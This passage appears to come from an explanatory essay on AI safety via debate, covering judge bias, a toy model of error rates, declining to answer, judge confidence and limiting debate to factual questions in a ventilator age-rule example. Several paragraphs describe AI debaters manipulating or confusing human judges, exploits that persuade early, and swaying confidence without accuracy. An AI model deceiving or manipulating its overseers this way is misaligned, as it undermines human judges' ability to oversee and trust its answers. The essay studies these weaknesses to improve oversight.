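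An invariance test could pick out judges whose verdicts do not depend on wording or order. Stubborn judges would pass it too, so developers would need to check separately that judges change their minds when they learn relevant facts.

The instructions given to judges and debaters may also matter. Irving and colleagues cite evidence that asking people what they know, instead of what they believe, can raise their scores on science tests. They also cite research in which strong negative emotions surprisingly reduced belief bias. Requiring debaters always to stay calm could therefore make some judges worse.

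Evidence on the value of extra time is mixed. Two of the studies Irving and colleagues cite found that time pressure affects belief bias, and a third did not. In the toy model, extra time helps if judges use it to find flaws in unsound arguments, which lowers *u*. If they use it to think of reasons for their first opinion, it lowers *s* instead.

More time per verdict also means fewer verdicts. AISI lists this trade-off among its open questions and points to research suggesting that people should decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard, because extra thought helps little in either case. Developers could collect most verdicts quickly and ask judges to take longer on the arguments that win most often, since those are the most likely to contain an exploit if the debaters have found one.

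### Declining to answer

Irving and Askell say the most powerful remedy is to give up on some questions. If developers learn that people judge certain kinds of question badly, they can stop the AI from claiming to answer those questions.

The toy model shows why using debate selectively could help. Suppose judges are initially wrong on 30% of the harder half of questions and 5% of the easier half, with *s* at 0.5 and *u* at 0.1 for both. Debate lowers the error rate on the harder half to 22% but raises it on the easier half to 12%, so the average barely changes, from 17.5% to 17%. If developers use debate only for the harder half and keep the judges' first verdicts on the easier half, the average falls to 13.5%.

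Developers don't know these error rates for moral questions. They could treat near-unanimous agreement on a question as a sign that debating it is more likely to do harm than good, and leave it out. That would stop debaters from undermining a good moral consensus but also from correcting a bad one, and people have sometimes agreed on terrible things.

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard, but only if the debater defends that position successfully. Otherwise, the best strategy might be to argue that nobody can ever know anything. A debater who was losing on the age rule could still try to confuse the judge enough to get a draw.

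Judges' confidence is a useful guide to their accuracy only in some conditions. In the debates, more confident judges were right more often. But the single adviser raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. A skilled manipulator could presumably make a judge feel confident too.

Irving and colleagues also suggest checking the judge's opinion after every statement. If, by the end of the debate, it still swings towards whoever spoke last, the debate has not settled the question. Alexander's opinion swung this way between Velikovsky and his critics. Developers could discard such verdicts without knowing which answer was right. The check would miss an exploit that persuades a judge early and makes later replies ineffective, because the judge's opinion would look settled.

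### Debating only the facts

Developers could also use debate only for the factual parts of a moral question. In the ventilator case, debaters would argue about how strongly age predicts survival, how many lives an age rule would save, and how often doctors would misapply it. A public body or an ethics committee would decide whether age should count.

This limits the debate to claims that an honest opponent can check, and developers can test the judges on similar questions with known answers. Judges with firm values can take part without having to defend them, and easily swayed judges hear fewer arguments that nobody can check.

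The division is hard to maintain because, as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes, values are entangled with many facts. Even the choice of facts to debate can favour one side. Figures on years of life saved make the age rule look attractive, while figures on how many older people would avoid hospitals if it existed make it look harmful, and both sets could be accurate. Developers could let each side choose half of the factual questions, so that neither controls which considerations the committee sees.

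Debaters could also work out what follows from each moral standard without arguing for any of them. One debater might claim that a hospital should ignore age once it knows a patient's chance of survival if it wants to save the most lives, but should consider age if it wants to save the most years of life. The opponent could challenge either claim. The committee would not have to choose between standards if all the ones it takes seriously led to the same policy. Otherwise, it would know what it would give up with each choice, but the AI would not have told it whether age should count.
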